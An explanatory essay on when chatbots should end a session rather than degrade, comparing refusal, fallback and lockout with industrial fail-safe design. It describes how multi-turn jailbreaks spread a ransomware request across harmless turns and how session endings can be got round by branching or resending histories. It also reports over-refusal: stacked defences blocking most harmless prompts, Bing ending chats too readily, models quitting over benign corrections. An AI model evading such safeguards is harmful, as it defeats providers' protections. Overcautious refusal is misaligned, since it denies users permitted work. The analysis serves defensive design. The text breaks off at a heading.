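# When a language model should end a session rather than degrade gracefully

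## What does it mean for a language model to fail closed?

A system fails closed if it denies service when a case is doubtful or a fault occurs, and fails open if it keeps serving. Both terms come from engineering, where they describe things like door locks and computer permissions. Companies that offer large language models (programs that write text in reply to text) to the public are called providers. They prohibit some uses, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers. Some people try to get that help anyway, and a provider's safeguards often cannot determine whether a given conversation is such an attempt. The simplest way for a chatbot to fail closed is to end the session. A session is one continuous conversation, or one continuous run of a model working as an agent, in which the model can still read earlier messages. It consists of turns, each made up of one user message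 and the model's reply.

Suppose a user spends seven turns asking how companies schedule backups, how file encryption works, and which permissions a shared drive needs. In the eighth, the user asks for a script that pauses the backups while it encrypts the drive. On its own, this request could also look harmless, because a systems administrator might want the script to rehearse a recovery. But such a script is also the core of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If the user planned the sequence, the conversation is a multi-turn jailbreak, an attempt to get forbidden help by spreading the request over several turns that each look harmless. If the user is an administrator rehearsing a recovery, treating the request or the session as an attack would be a false positive.

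The alarm typically comes from a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores how dangerous messages or replies are. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that detect both requests for restricted tasks and harmful output from the main model. At turn eight the score falls in the middle of the range, and the provider has to decide how to respond.

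### From a full answer to a locked account

The provider has at least seven options, which run roughly from mild to severe.

| Response at turn eight | What an honest user keeps | What an attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything | Everything, including the script |
| Limited answer | The session and part of the answer | The session and whatever the partial answer gives away |
| Refusal | The session, minus one answer | The session, and the chance to rephrase at turn nine |
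| Fallback | The session and a weaker model's answer | The session and whatever help the weaker model gives |
| Pause until the user edits the message | The first seven turns, but no progress without a change | The first seven turns and a free choice of new wording |
| Ending the session | The replies so far, the account, the right to start again | The replies so far, the account, the right to start again |
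| Locking the account | Only what the user has already copied | Copied replies, and any other account the attacker can open |

A limited answer might explain how encryption and backups interact but leave out the script. The provider can limit answers openly or secretly. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described an outcry over Anthropic's stated policy of quietly limiting Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to another model. An attacker may learn less about where the safeguards are if the limit is hidden, but an honest user gets a poor answer with no reason to distrust it.

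Refusal means declining one request while the session stays open. It can wrongly block people like the administrator in the example. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that harmless security work can trigger the classifier for cyberattacks.

Fallback passes a flagged request to a less capable model in the same session. It ranks above refusal, even though the user gets an answer, because its effect lasts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that in the Claude apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The user therefore gets more help on the flagged turn than a refusal would give, but may get less help on later turns. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they must either edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Anthropic's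 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same choice for another line of its models.

Ending a session closes the conversation so that nobody can add another message to it. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer chat apps, it left the user's other conversations open and let the user start a new one immediately. It also let users edit an earlier message and continue from there on a new branch. A user who can return to turn seven and write a different eighth message loses little more than they would from a pause. An ending meant to take away those seven turns must also prevent branching.

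Lockout, the blocking of an account after repeated failures or violations, is the only response in the table that reaches beyond the session.

### Why the session is a natural unit to cut

A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the model rereads all of it at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless, so developers who connect their own software to Claude send the full history with each request. (A trial feature stores the history on Anthropic's side instead.) The model therefore reads fifteen messages at turn eight (seven earlier messages from the user, seven replies and the new message) and seventeen at turn nine.

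Multi-turn jailbreaks are possible because the model rereads the earlier conversation at each turn, and a refusal doesn't remove that conversation. After a refusal, the model still reads the ninth message in the context of seven cooperative turns about backups and encryption. Ending the session removes that context, so the attacker has to rebuild it in a new conversation, starting from a single message.

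Classifiers can also check more than the latest message. Anthropic's checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also warns that a user who switches back after a fallback may trigger the check again while the original request remains in the conversation. For an honest user in that position, starting a new session may be quicker.

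Ending a session does not always keep its text out of later ones. Memory features can carry text from one conversation into the next. Developers who use the programming interface store the history themselves and can even insert replies that the model never gave, so they can send the same seven turns again with a new eighth message. To end a session for these developers, a provider would have to recognise the history when it came back. Anthropic already does something similar for fallbacks. For about an hour, it keeps a hash (a short fingerprint) of the conversation so far and uses it to send later requests straight to the weaker model.

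### Closed at which level?

A book on system design by engineers at Google gives a standard example of the choice between failing open and failing closed. If an access control list, which records who may use what, fails to load, a system built for reliability assumes "allow all" and keeps running, while a system built for security assumes "deny all" and locks down. The book calls these two aims "clearly at odds".

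Graceful degradation, which lies between the two, means continuing to operate with reduced function. Google's example is Gmail's simple mode, which drops the elaborate styling and search suggestions but still lets people open their messages. Engineers also use the related term "fail soft", which the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines as selectively ending nonessential processing when a failure is imminent.

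In this vocabulary, a full answer at turn eight fails open, while the limited answer and the fallback are forms of graceful degradation. A refusal is harder to classify because it fails closed for the request but open for the session. Ending the session fails closed for the session but open for the account, since the account's owner can immediately start a new one. Calling a model "fail closed" is not very informative unless we specify whether we mean the request, the session or the account.

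The doubt at turn eight also differs in kind from the doubt in Google's example. When an access list fails to load, something has broken and the system has lost its means of judging anybody. At turn eight nothing has broken. The classifier works, and the uncertainty is about the user. Language-model services do have faults of the older sort: if the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic's interface returns the original refusal, which is failing closed in the strict sense, for one request. But ambiguous conversations are probably much more common than faults on a service with many users. A rule that ends sessions on mere doubt would then stop far more honest people than a rule confined to faults. (Safety engineers call the activation of a safety shutdown when no hazard is present a spurious trip.)

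### The 1975 argument for denying by default

Two MIT computer scientists, Saltzer and Schroeder, made the classic case for failing closed in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers is "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access by default and grants it only under conditions its designers specify.

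Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying access by default because of how mistakes come to light. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should have access, so the fault is soon noticed. If a mechanism for excluding people is faulty, it tends to let them in, and normal use may never reveal the fault because normal users seldom try to reach what they shouldn't. They added that the designers of any large system will give some of its contents too little thought, and that denying access to those by default is safer.

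A general-purpose chatbot instead answers by default, and the classifier picks out the exceptions. Nobody can list in advance every question that such a model may answer, so the permission-first design suits only narrow products, such as an assistant that only tracks parcels. Answering by default has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder described. If the classifier misses turn eight, the attacker takes the script and has no reason to report the error. When the classifier stops a session wrongly, the user notices before the provider does. Anthropic asks people to report requests that it has blocked wrongly, but it gets no report from a user who simply goes elsewhere.

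It is also doubtful that the principle of fail-safe defaults extends to ending a session. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, the security researcher Fabio Massacci reconstructs the argument with a user called Alice, who has some information, asks for more and is refused. Alice still has what she had before, so the denial has done no harm. A refusal at turn eight fits this pattern, but ending the session takes away a working conversation that the administrator has built up over seven turns. Saltzer and Schroeder treated withdrawing access already in use as a separate problem. An owner who suddenly realises that a file holds sensitive data may not be able to let the current reader finish, yet immediate withdrawal "may severely disrupt the user".

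Massacci's main objection is that denial leads to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard a system guards against cannot cause harm, only when the system exists to protect information. Denial can be dangerous when a system controls physical things. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, a denial-of-service attack, which aims to stop people from using a system, cut building heaters off from their server. The heaters rebooted repeatedly but failed to restore the connection, and the heating eventually shut down in freezing weather. A chatbot that answers questions resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's case, but an agent halfway through moving a company's files is more like the heaters, because stopping it could itself cause harm.

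### Safe for whom, and compared with what?

Part of the trouble is that "safe" is ambiguous. *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012), iDigHardware's guide to door hardware, gives the trade's definitions for electric locks: a fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks in a power cut, and a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. Unlocking protects people who have to get through the door in an emergency, while locking protects the property, and sometimes the occupants, from whoever is outside.

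The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its computer security glossary. It describes *fail safe* as a shutdown that prevents damage to data, property and life but may compromise security, and *fail secure* as one that preserves the secure state but may still allow damage. Google's engineers also use "safe" for failing open and "secure" for failing closed. Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" are therefore fail secure in NIST's and Google's terms. "Open" and "closed" avoid this confusion because they describe only whether the system allows or blocks access when it fails.

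Builders choose different settings for different doors. Stairwell doors that let people back onto a floor must unlock during a fire alarm, in case the stairs lead nowhere safe. An electric strike, the powered part of the frame that holds the latch, must be fail secure on a fire door, so that the door stays latched against the fire. Most electric locks let people out whether or not the power is on, because "locked" refers only to entry. Similarly, a provider can stop new messages from reaching the model and still let the administrator read and copy the seven earlier replies, as long as it keeps the transcript.

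Whether ending the session at turn eight is safer depends on whose safety is considered and which milder response it is compared with. It is safer for the company whose files an attacker means to encrypt, but not for the administrator who has a recovery test to run that night. Ending the session looks like a large gain over a full answer because it keeps the script from the attacker, but a refusal does that too. Compared with a refusal, ending the session adds only the loss of the previous seven turns and of the chance to rephrase at turn nine. The smaller benefit of denying these to an attacker has to justify what the administrator loses.

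## When does safety engineering treat stopping as safe?

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for refineries and chemical plants also have to weigh the harm a stop prevents against the losses it causes, and they have standards and formulas for doing so. Their main tool is the safety instrumented system. IEC (2003), the first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511, describes it as a combination of sensors, a logic solver and final elements. The sensors measure conditions such as pressure, the logic solver determines whether the readings require action, and the final elements, often valves, carry it out.

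*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline in which a section rated for 139 bar feeds a section rated for 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure. If at least two of them read 48 bar, the logic solver signals two shutdown valves to close, and either valve can stop the flow alone. In a chatbot, the classifiers would correspond to the transmitters, the provider's rule for combining their scores to the logic solver, and ending the session to closing the valves.

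### The failure that a standard calls safe

A safety instrumented system can fail by not acting when there is a real demand, meaning a situation where it should act, or by acting when there is no demand. The second failure is called a spurious trip. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists several other names for it, including "nuisance trip" and "premature closure". At turn eight of the ransomware example, the model would fail in the first way by giving the attacker the script, and in the second by cutting off the administrator.

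IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, classes the failures behind spurious trips as "safe failures" because a trip puts the plant into a safe state. Ye reports that safety engineers therefore often ignore spurious trips and concentrate on the chance that the system will fail to act when it is needed, which determines its official safety rating. IEC 61511 does require the specification for each safety function to include a maximum allowable spurious trip rate, but neither standard gives a formula for calculating the rate. Lundteigen and Rausand report that OREDA, a collection of data on equipment failures in the oil and gas industry, counts spurious trips as critical failures because they interrupt production.

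Some spurious trips happen because systems are designed to fail closed. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) explains that most safety-instrumented systems shut the process down when a component fails or the power goes out, as well as when the process is in trouble. As a result, they may stop a process that was running normally.

Ye gives two safety reasons to limit such stops, in addition to the obvious one of lost production. One is that after a false trip, people have to investigate, reset the system and restart the plant, and they can make mistakes at each step. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study in which half of refinery incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent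 events. At a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, a vessel exploded during a restart and killed two people. The operators had too little training on a new control system, and nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment beforehand.

That restart followed a planned outage, and the industry estimate is based on a 1992 source, so we can't use this evidence to estimate how many accidents false trips cause. But every false trip adds a restart that the plant would otherwise have avoided.

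Ye's other safety reason is that operators who no longer trust a system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of IEC 61511, defines a bypass as an action or facility that prevents all or part of the safety system from doing its job. A bypassed system doesn't respond to real demands, so too many "safe" failures can lead to dangerous ones. The 2003 edition told designers to minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running, and to protect bypass switches with key locks or passwords.

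Chatbot users can't turn off the provider's classifiers, but they can switch to another company's model. A provider that loses enough customers this way may make its classifiers less sensitive for everyone. That would weaken the protection against real attackers, much as a bypass weakens protection in a plant.

A false trip can itself cause an accident, so the label "safe failure" is sometimes wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while the car is moving. They also mention a valve that closes needlessly on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits the flow from a well into oil, gas and water. If fluid keeps flowing in while the outlet is shut, the pressure or the liquid level rises.

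### Voting among detectors

A designer can reduce spurious trips by installing several detectors and requiring more than one of them to agree. In an "M out of N" system, the system acts if at least M of its N detectors signal that it should. A one-out-of-two system seldom misses a real demand because either detector can trigger it alone, but this also means that a single detector can cause a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand state the general rule as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations".

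Ye's formulas for the spurious trip rate use three quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the rate at which a single detector fails by giving a false alarm, here per hour.
- β (beta) is the share of those failures that come from a common cause and affect all the detectors at once.
- MDT, the mean down time, is the average number of hours before someone repairs a detector that has failed.

For identical detectors, the rates are:

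- One out of two: 2λ
- Two out of three: 6(1 − β)²λ² · MDT + βλ

The first formula adds the false-alarm rates of two detectors. The second adds the rates of two routes to a false trip. On the first route, two detectors fail independently. Any of the three may fail first, at a combined rate of 3(1 − β)λ, and the probability that one of the remaining two also fails before the repair is about 2(1 − β)λ · MDT. Multiplying these gives the first term. On the second route, a common cause sets off all three detectors together at a rate of βλ, and voting can't prevent the trip because all three give the same false alarm.

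Suppose each detector gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours on average (λ = 0.0001), a tenth of these failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), and repairs take 8 hours (MDT = 8). The one-out-of-two system trips falsely 0.0002 times an hour, or about 1.75 times a year (8,760 hours). For the two-out-of-three system, the first term is about 0.0000004 and the second is 0.00001, which together give about 0.09 false trips a year, or one every eleven years.

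| Arrangement | False trips per year | Detectors that can fail silently before the system misses a real demand |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.88 | None |
| One out of two | 1.75 | One |
| Two out of two | 0.09 | None |
| Two out of three | 0.09 | One |

The table shows why designers like two out of three. It has nearly as few false trips as two out of two, but it still works if one detector has failed unnoticed. It is somewhat worse than one out of two at catching real demands, because two failed detectors disable either arrangement, and three detectors form three pairs that could fail instead of one.

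In the two-out-of-three example, about 96% of the remaining false trips come from common causes. The system would trip falsely about once in 240 years if β were zero, and about once in 2.3 years if β were 0.5. Ye notes that one industry handbook drops the first term and uses βλ for every arrangement that requires at least two detectors to agree. On that approximation, adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't reduce false trips unless it also lowers β.

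In the NASA report *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, Butler (2008) warns that common cause faults can defeat all of a system's redundancy. Butler's examples include software bugs, manufacturing defects, lightning and dependence on a single power supply. For classifiers, shared training data would be the equivalent of a single power supply.

### What this means for stacked classifiers

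A provider may run one classifier on the user's messages, another on the model's replies and a third on the whole conversation. If any one of them can end the session, this is a one-out-of-three system. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows how to calculate the combined false alarm rate for this kind of rule. If the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is one minus the product of each classifier's probability of not giving a false alarm. Three classifiers that each give a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs would together give one on just under 3%. If the false alarms are not independent, the combined rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates.

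In the same paper, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 test cases and the best pair detected 48. A third classifier detected no additional cases, so it could only add false alarms. A provider could hold the combined false alarm rate steady by making each classifier less sensitive, but they would probably detect fewer cases, and the paper did not test how many fewer.

When any one classifier can trigger a stop, shared errors reduce the number of false stops, because several classifiers then object to the same harmless prompts. Lundteigen and Rausand list a one-out-of-two formula with this correction, (2 − β)λ, in which a common cause produces one trip instead of two. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found the same effect in defences against jailbreaks. If the defences' errors had been independent, 81% of the harmless prompts would have been refused by at least one defence.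 The actual figure was 60%, and the defence with the most false refusals accounted for 39% by itself.

These figures came from measuring each defence separately and combining the refusals. When all seven defences ran together, they refused 83% of harmless prompts and 99.5% of a separate set of harmless traffic. No company could sell a chatbot that refused so much, so these rates are a poor guide to commercial products. But a provider that tests its classifiers one at a time and adds up the results could badly underestimate how many honest users the whole stack will stop.

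The alternative is to require a quorum. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model will read. The defence takes votes from several layers of a neural network and raises an alarm only if enough of them agree. With n voting layers, a required share q and a false alarm rate of e for each layer, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(q − e)²). If e is 10% and half the layers must agree, this limit is about 4% with ten layers and about 0.2% with twenty.

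This bound assumes that the layers' errors are roughly independent. That is a strong assumption for parts of one network that process the same text, and it is doubtful even for separate models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained on overlapping data develop shared biases, so full independence is unattainable.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how strong the overlap can be. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Answering legal questions is a different task from spotting attacks, so we can't use 87% as the β for safety classifiers, but the result suggests that β may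 be far higher than the 0.1 in the worked example.

The comparison with plant detectors is also imperfect because the formulas above describe broken detectors, whereas the alarm at turn eight comes from a working classifier. Lundteigen and Rausand treat this sort of case separately, as a "false demand", such as when a fire detector mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire or responds to a welder's real flame. They add the rate of false demands to the total without any reduction for voting.

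Three flame detectors with a welder in view will all correctly report a flame. Similarly, three good classifiers may well agree about the script at turn eight, whoever asks for it. Voting can remove errors peculiar to one classifier, such as an odd reaction to a particular phrase. To avoid stopping the administrator, the provider needs a different kind of information, such as evidence of who is asking and why.

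### Systems that cannot simply stop

A spurious trip leaves the plant safe only if the plant has a safe state to enter. Railway signalling has had one since the nineteenth century. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces fail-safe design to signals that showed "stop" whenever a wire broke or a relay failed. Trains that are standing still can't run into each other. A furnace also has a safe state, because it cools down once a valve cuts off its fuel. In both cases, the designer can make a loss of power trigger the safe state without anyone having to act.

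An aircraft in flight has no safe state to stop in, because it has to keep flying until it lands. Its flight controls must therefore be fail-operational. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) quotes a textbook definition of fail-operational systems as ones that "remain operational and provide a minimal level of service" after a failure. Some industrial processes have the same problem. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while somebody or something keeps controlling the process.

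Stolte and colleagues found that engineers used these terms inconsistently, so they proposed stricter definitions. They define a safe state as one in which "a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". After a fault, a fail-safe system stops working and enters a defined condition that keeps it safe. A fail-degraded system stays safe and keeps working at reduced performance, like a car engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. A fail-operational system stays safe and keeps its normal performance, which is a stricter requirement than the textbook's. Falling back to a weaker model resembles limp-home mode, and ending the session is fail-safe if the ended session is safe.

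A car can stop more safely than an aircraft in flight, but less safely than a train. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that a driverless taxi that stops after a major failure can disrupt the traffic around it, and argues that stopping alone is insufficient for highly automated cars. Standards for such vehicles describe a "minimal risk condition", which the car should reach when it can't complete its trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition may still be too risky to count as safe. If the car pulls over, other drivers have to adapt to it.

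For this reason, Stolte and colleagues insist that nobody can judge whether a state is safe by looking at one component alone. Their example is an electric steering system with two motors. If the first motor has a fault, it stops applying force. That is a safe response for the motor, but the car is safe only if the second motor is strong enough to steer by itself.

An accident at the First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi in 2002 shows that stopped equipment can still be dangerous. According to the CSB, a distillation column had been shut down for five weeks, and the staff believed they had isolated it. But about 1,200 gallons of the raw material mononitrotoluene were still inside, and steam leaking through valves kept heating it. The material decomposed and the column exploded, injuring three workers.

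### Is a stopped conversation a safe state?

IEC 61511 defines a safety function by reference to "a specific hazardous event" and requires a definition of the safe state for each function. A designer therefore can't call a state safe in general. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar view, calling a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. We can apply the same test to conversations by naming a hazard and asking whether it can still cause harm after the session has ended.

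If the hazard is another dangerous reply in the same session, a closed session is a safe state because the model can't reply again. A refusal also reaches a safe state, but only until the user sends the next message.

For industrial plants, IEC 61511 says that once a safety system has put the process into a safe state, the process should normally stay there until someone resets it. The people who do this act deliberately and are supposed to have found out what went wrong first. In a consumer chatbot, the user who triggered the stop can reset it by opening a new chat, so an ended session is not a safe state if the hazard is that the attacker obtains the script at all.

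Closing a session also doesn't protect anyone from what the model has already written. The seven earlier replies remain, a little like the material left in the distillation column. They pose little risk if they contain only ordinary facts about backups and encryption, but if the attacker already has most of the script in harmless-looking pieces, the stop comes too late to make anyone safe.

Finally, some hazards come from the stop itself, as with the airbag and the separator valve. Examples include interrupting an agent during a file transfer and cutting off a person in crisis who has nobody else to talk to. In these cases the provider can't assume that a closed session is a safe state, and it may need to keep some service running.

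## Which products end conversations, and by what rule?

Microsoft and Anthropic have both released chatbots that end sessions. In 2023 Microsoft capped the number of turns in every Bing Chat conversation, regardless of content, because long conversations tended to go wrong. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude end some conversations, depending on how the model interprets them, in case it has welfare worth protecting. Neither company introduced the practice mainly to stop jailbreaks.

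### Bing Chat's cap on turns

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. A week later, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive, and that users could provoke Bing into a tone its designers hadn't intended. It explained that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. At that point Microsoft was only considering a tool that would let users clear the context themselves.

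Within days, Microsoft instead imposed a hard limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day, which it announced on 17 February in a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user clicked a broom icon to clear the context, including anything that was confusing the model.

Microsoft defended the five-turn limit with usage data. It said the "vast majority" of testers found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is little help in judging how the limit affected users. If Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages make 25 turns, five times the new limit, and the company gave no figure for conversations of six to 24 turns.

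Many testers soon asked for longer chats. Five days after announcing the cap, Microsoft explained in *The new Bing and Edge* that "a handful of cases" had prompted it, of a kind that internal testing would not typically find. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and added a turn counter because users found it hard to anticipate when they would have to start again. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that the limits rose to 10 and 120 in March. By 25 March, just over five weeks after the cap was announced, the session limit had quadrupled to 20 turns and the daily limit was 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

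In the ransomware example, a five-turn cap would close the session three turns before the request for the script, but a 20-turn cap would not close it in time. The cap doesn't depend on a classifier or any judgement about the user, so it avoids misclassifying the administrator as an attacker, but it stops both of them. Since everyone knows the limit in advance, the administrator can save the useful replies, and the attacker can plan a shorter sequence.

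Microsoft treated the cap as a matter of quality. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's document on its safeguards, lists the cap under "limiting conversational drift", separately from the measures against misuse. When a classifier flagged harmful text, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search.

Bing also ended some chats because of their content. According to *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), either a classifier could trigger the ending, or the model could follow an instruction to stop responding and end the conversation whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". That instruction is broad enough to cover a user who is merely annoyed about a wrong answer. Users complained that Bing ended chats too often, which Ensign and colleagues attribute to Microsoft probably wanting to avoid controversial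 replies.

### Claude's last resort

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end a conversation by calling a tool, a function that the chat software then carries out. Anthropic allows this as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user explicitly asks to end the chat. According to Ensign and colleagues, the tool's instructions in July 2025 also required Claude to give an explicit warning first and, if the user had asked to end the chat, to have them confirm that they understood it was permanent.

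As an exception, Anthropic directs Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues list are broader, covering any potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm. The exception is meant for people who could be left without help if the chat closed, but it also keeps the session open for a user who reveals a plan to hurt somebody. Claude can still refuse to help with the plan.

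Ending a conversation doesn't affect the rest of the user's account. Anthropic still lets users branch from an ended conversation so that they don't lose "important long-running conversations", though an attacker can use branching too.

Anthropic built the feature mainly to protect the model's possible welfare, not to prevent jailbreaks. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and describes the feature as a low-cost precaution in case it does. It mentions only briefly in its announcement that the feature is also relevant to safeguards.

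The evidence behind the feature came from a welfare assessment that Anthropic carried out before releasing Claude Opus 4, which examined the model's self-reported preferences and its behaviour. Anthropic found a strong preference against harmful tasks and "a pattern of apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations where Claude could leave, it tended to end the harmful ones. The harmful requests included requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable terrorism. Claude mostly reacted in these ways when users persisted after repeated refusals, which is the situation the last-resort rule describes. The findings don't measure how many attacks the feature would stop or how many honest users it would cut off.

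The last-resort rule works poorly against a multi-turn jailbreak because it depends on earlier refusals. At turn eight of the ransomware example, Claude has answered seven questions and refused none, so the rule doesn't let it end the session. The rule would catch a clumsier attacker who asks for ransomware outright and keeps asking after a refusal, but in that case Claude is already withholding the script by refusing.

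Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a journalist describes trying to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but Claude kept chatting. One attempt is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Anthropic reserving the feature for extreme cases.

### The rule in late 2026, and other assistants

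Anthropic has since tied the feature to a rule in its *Usage Policy*, which now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company announced the change, which took effect on 12 November, in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October. According to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (2026), the rule applies only to extreme and repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on models.

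Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes ending the conversation as the main means of enforcement and notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans for cruelty. But the policy's general terms let Anthropic suspend or terminate the access of anyone it suspects of a violation.

The feature has also expanded since it began with two models in the consumer chat apps. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Claude could end extreme conversations both on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The new clause covers Anthropic's models in general and names no versions. Ending a session in Claude Code can interrupt work on a user's files, so a mistaken ending could do more harm there than in a chat.

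The policy treats jailbreaks separately, as an abuse of the platform. It describes real-time safeguards that block or limit certain outputs, and states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". As Goa points out, nobody has published figures on how often Claude ends chats, so it is harder to judge how carefully Claude applies its own rule for ending them.

Auren/Seren, a subscription service for personal growth that runs on Claude, goes further than Anthropic's own apps by letting the model block a user from all conversations for a period the model sets. Ensign and colleagues report that the block can be permanent, though this tends to happen only after abuse or serious violations of the terms of service.

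### When do models leave if they have the option?

Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, also ran experiments on a wide range of models. They gave the models three ways to leave a conversation, which they call "bailing". A model could call a tool, write a set phrase, or answer an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave.

The researchers took realistic conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of chats between people and OpenAI's models. They had three openly available models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B) respond to every user message in each conversation. The share of conversations that a model left at least once ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model and the method.

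These raw figures are probably too high. The inserted question produced false positives, which the researchers put at 22%. The models were also continuing conversations begun by a different model, which alone could raise the rate of leaving up to fourfold, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. After correcting for both problems, they estimated a rate of 0.06% to 7%. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 600 to 70,000 closed sessions. Some of these would be justified, because real logs include abuse and harmful requests.

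Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 WildChat conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had left. As expected, many involved harmful requests or abusive users. But the model also left when users correctly pointed out its mistakes, wrote in capital letters or discussed writer's block. Harmless role-play could also lead it to leave, perhaps because jailbreaks often use role-play. The researchers think Anthropic's condition that a model leave only as a last resort is a way to reduce such errors, but they warn that it may also rule out some appropriate exits.

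To compare more models, they wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single-message prompts, of which 1,460 concern harm. Most models seldom left over one harmful message. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rates also changed with the wording of the option to leave, and the three methods led the same model to leave over different prompts, so a provider cannot assume that results for one design will hold for another.

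Leaving overlaps with refusing, but the two can come apart. The researchers estimated how often a model would leave without also refusing:

| Test | Left without refusing |
|---|---|
| Real conversations, three models | 0–13% |
| BailBench, most models | Under 2% |
| BailBench, two Qwen models after a jailbreak | Up to 34%, from 0–2% without one |
| BailBench, Qwen3-8B after edits to suppress refusals | Up to 31%, from 3% before |

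These figures are approximations for the tool and the set phrase. A model that leaves may write nothing else, so the researchers could not observe whether it would have refused. For each prompt, they estimated how often the model would leave without refusing by multiplying the chance that it would leave by the chance that it would not refuse. This estimate is too high if the model tends to leave on the occasions when it would have refused.

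The jailbreak result matters most for security. The researchers placed a known jailbreak message and a compliant reply before each BailBench prompt. This tended to make the models refuse less but leave more often. An option to leave might therefore catch some attacks that get past refusal.

The evidence for using it that way is thin. Both models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and the researchers did not test attacks that build up over many harmless-looking turns. Their jailbreaks arrived in a single opening message, which may itself have made the models more likely to leave, and a series of seven ordinary questions about backups and encryption contains no such message.

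## What do the gentler responses protect, and where do they fail?

When the suspicious request arrives at turn eight of the ransomware example, the provider could degrade gracefully by leaving the script out of the answer, passing the request to a weaker model, or quietly making the answer worse. All three options keep the session open and preserve the seven turns that the administrator has built up. They preserve those turns for an attacker too, so the risk depends largely on what the eighth reply reveals. It also matters whether the user can tell that the answer is worse than usual.

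### Limited answers

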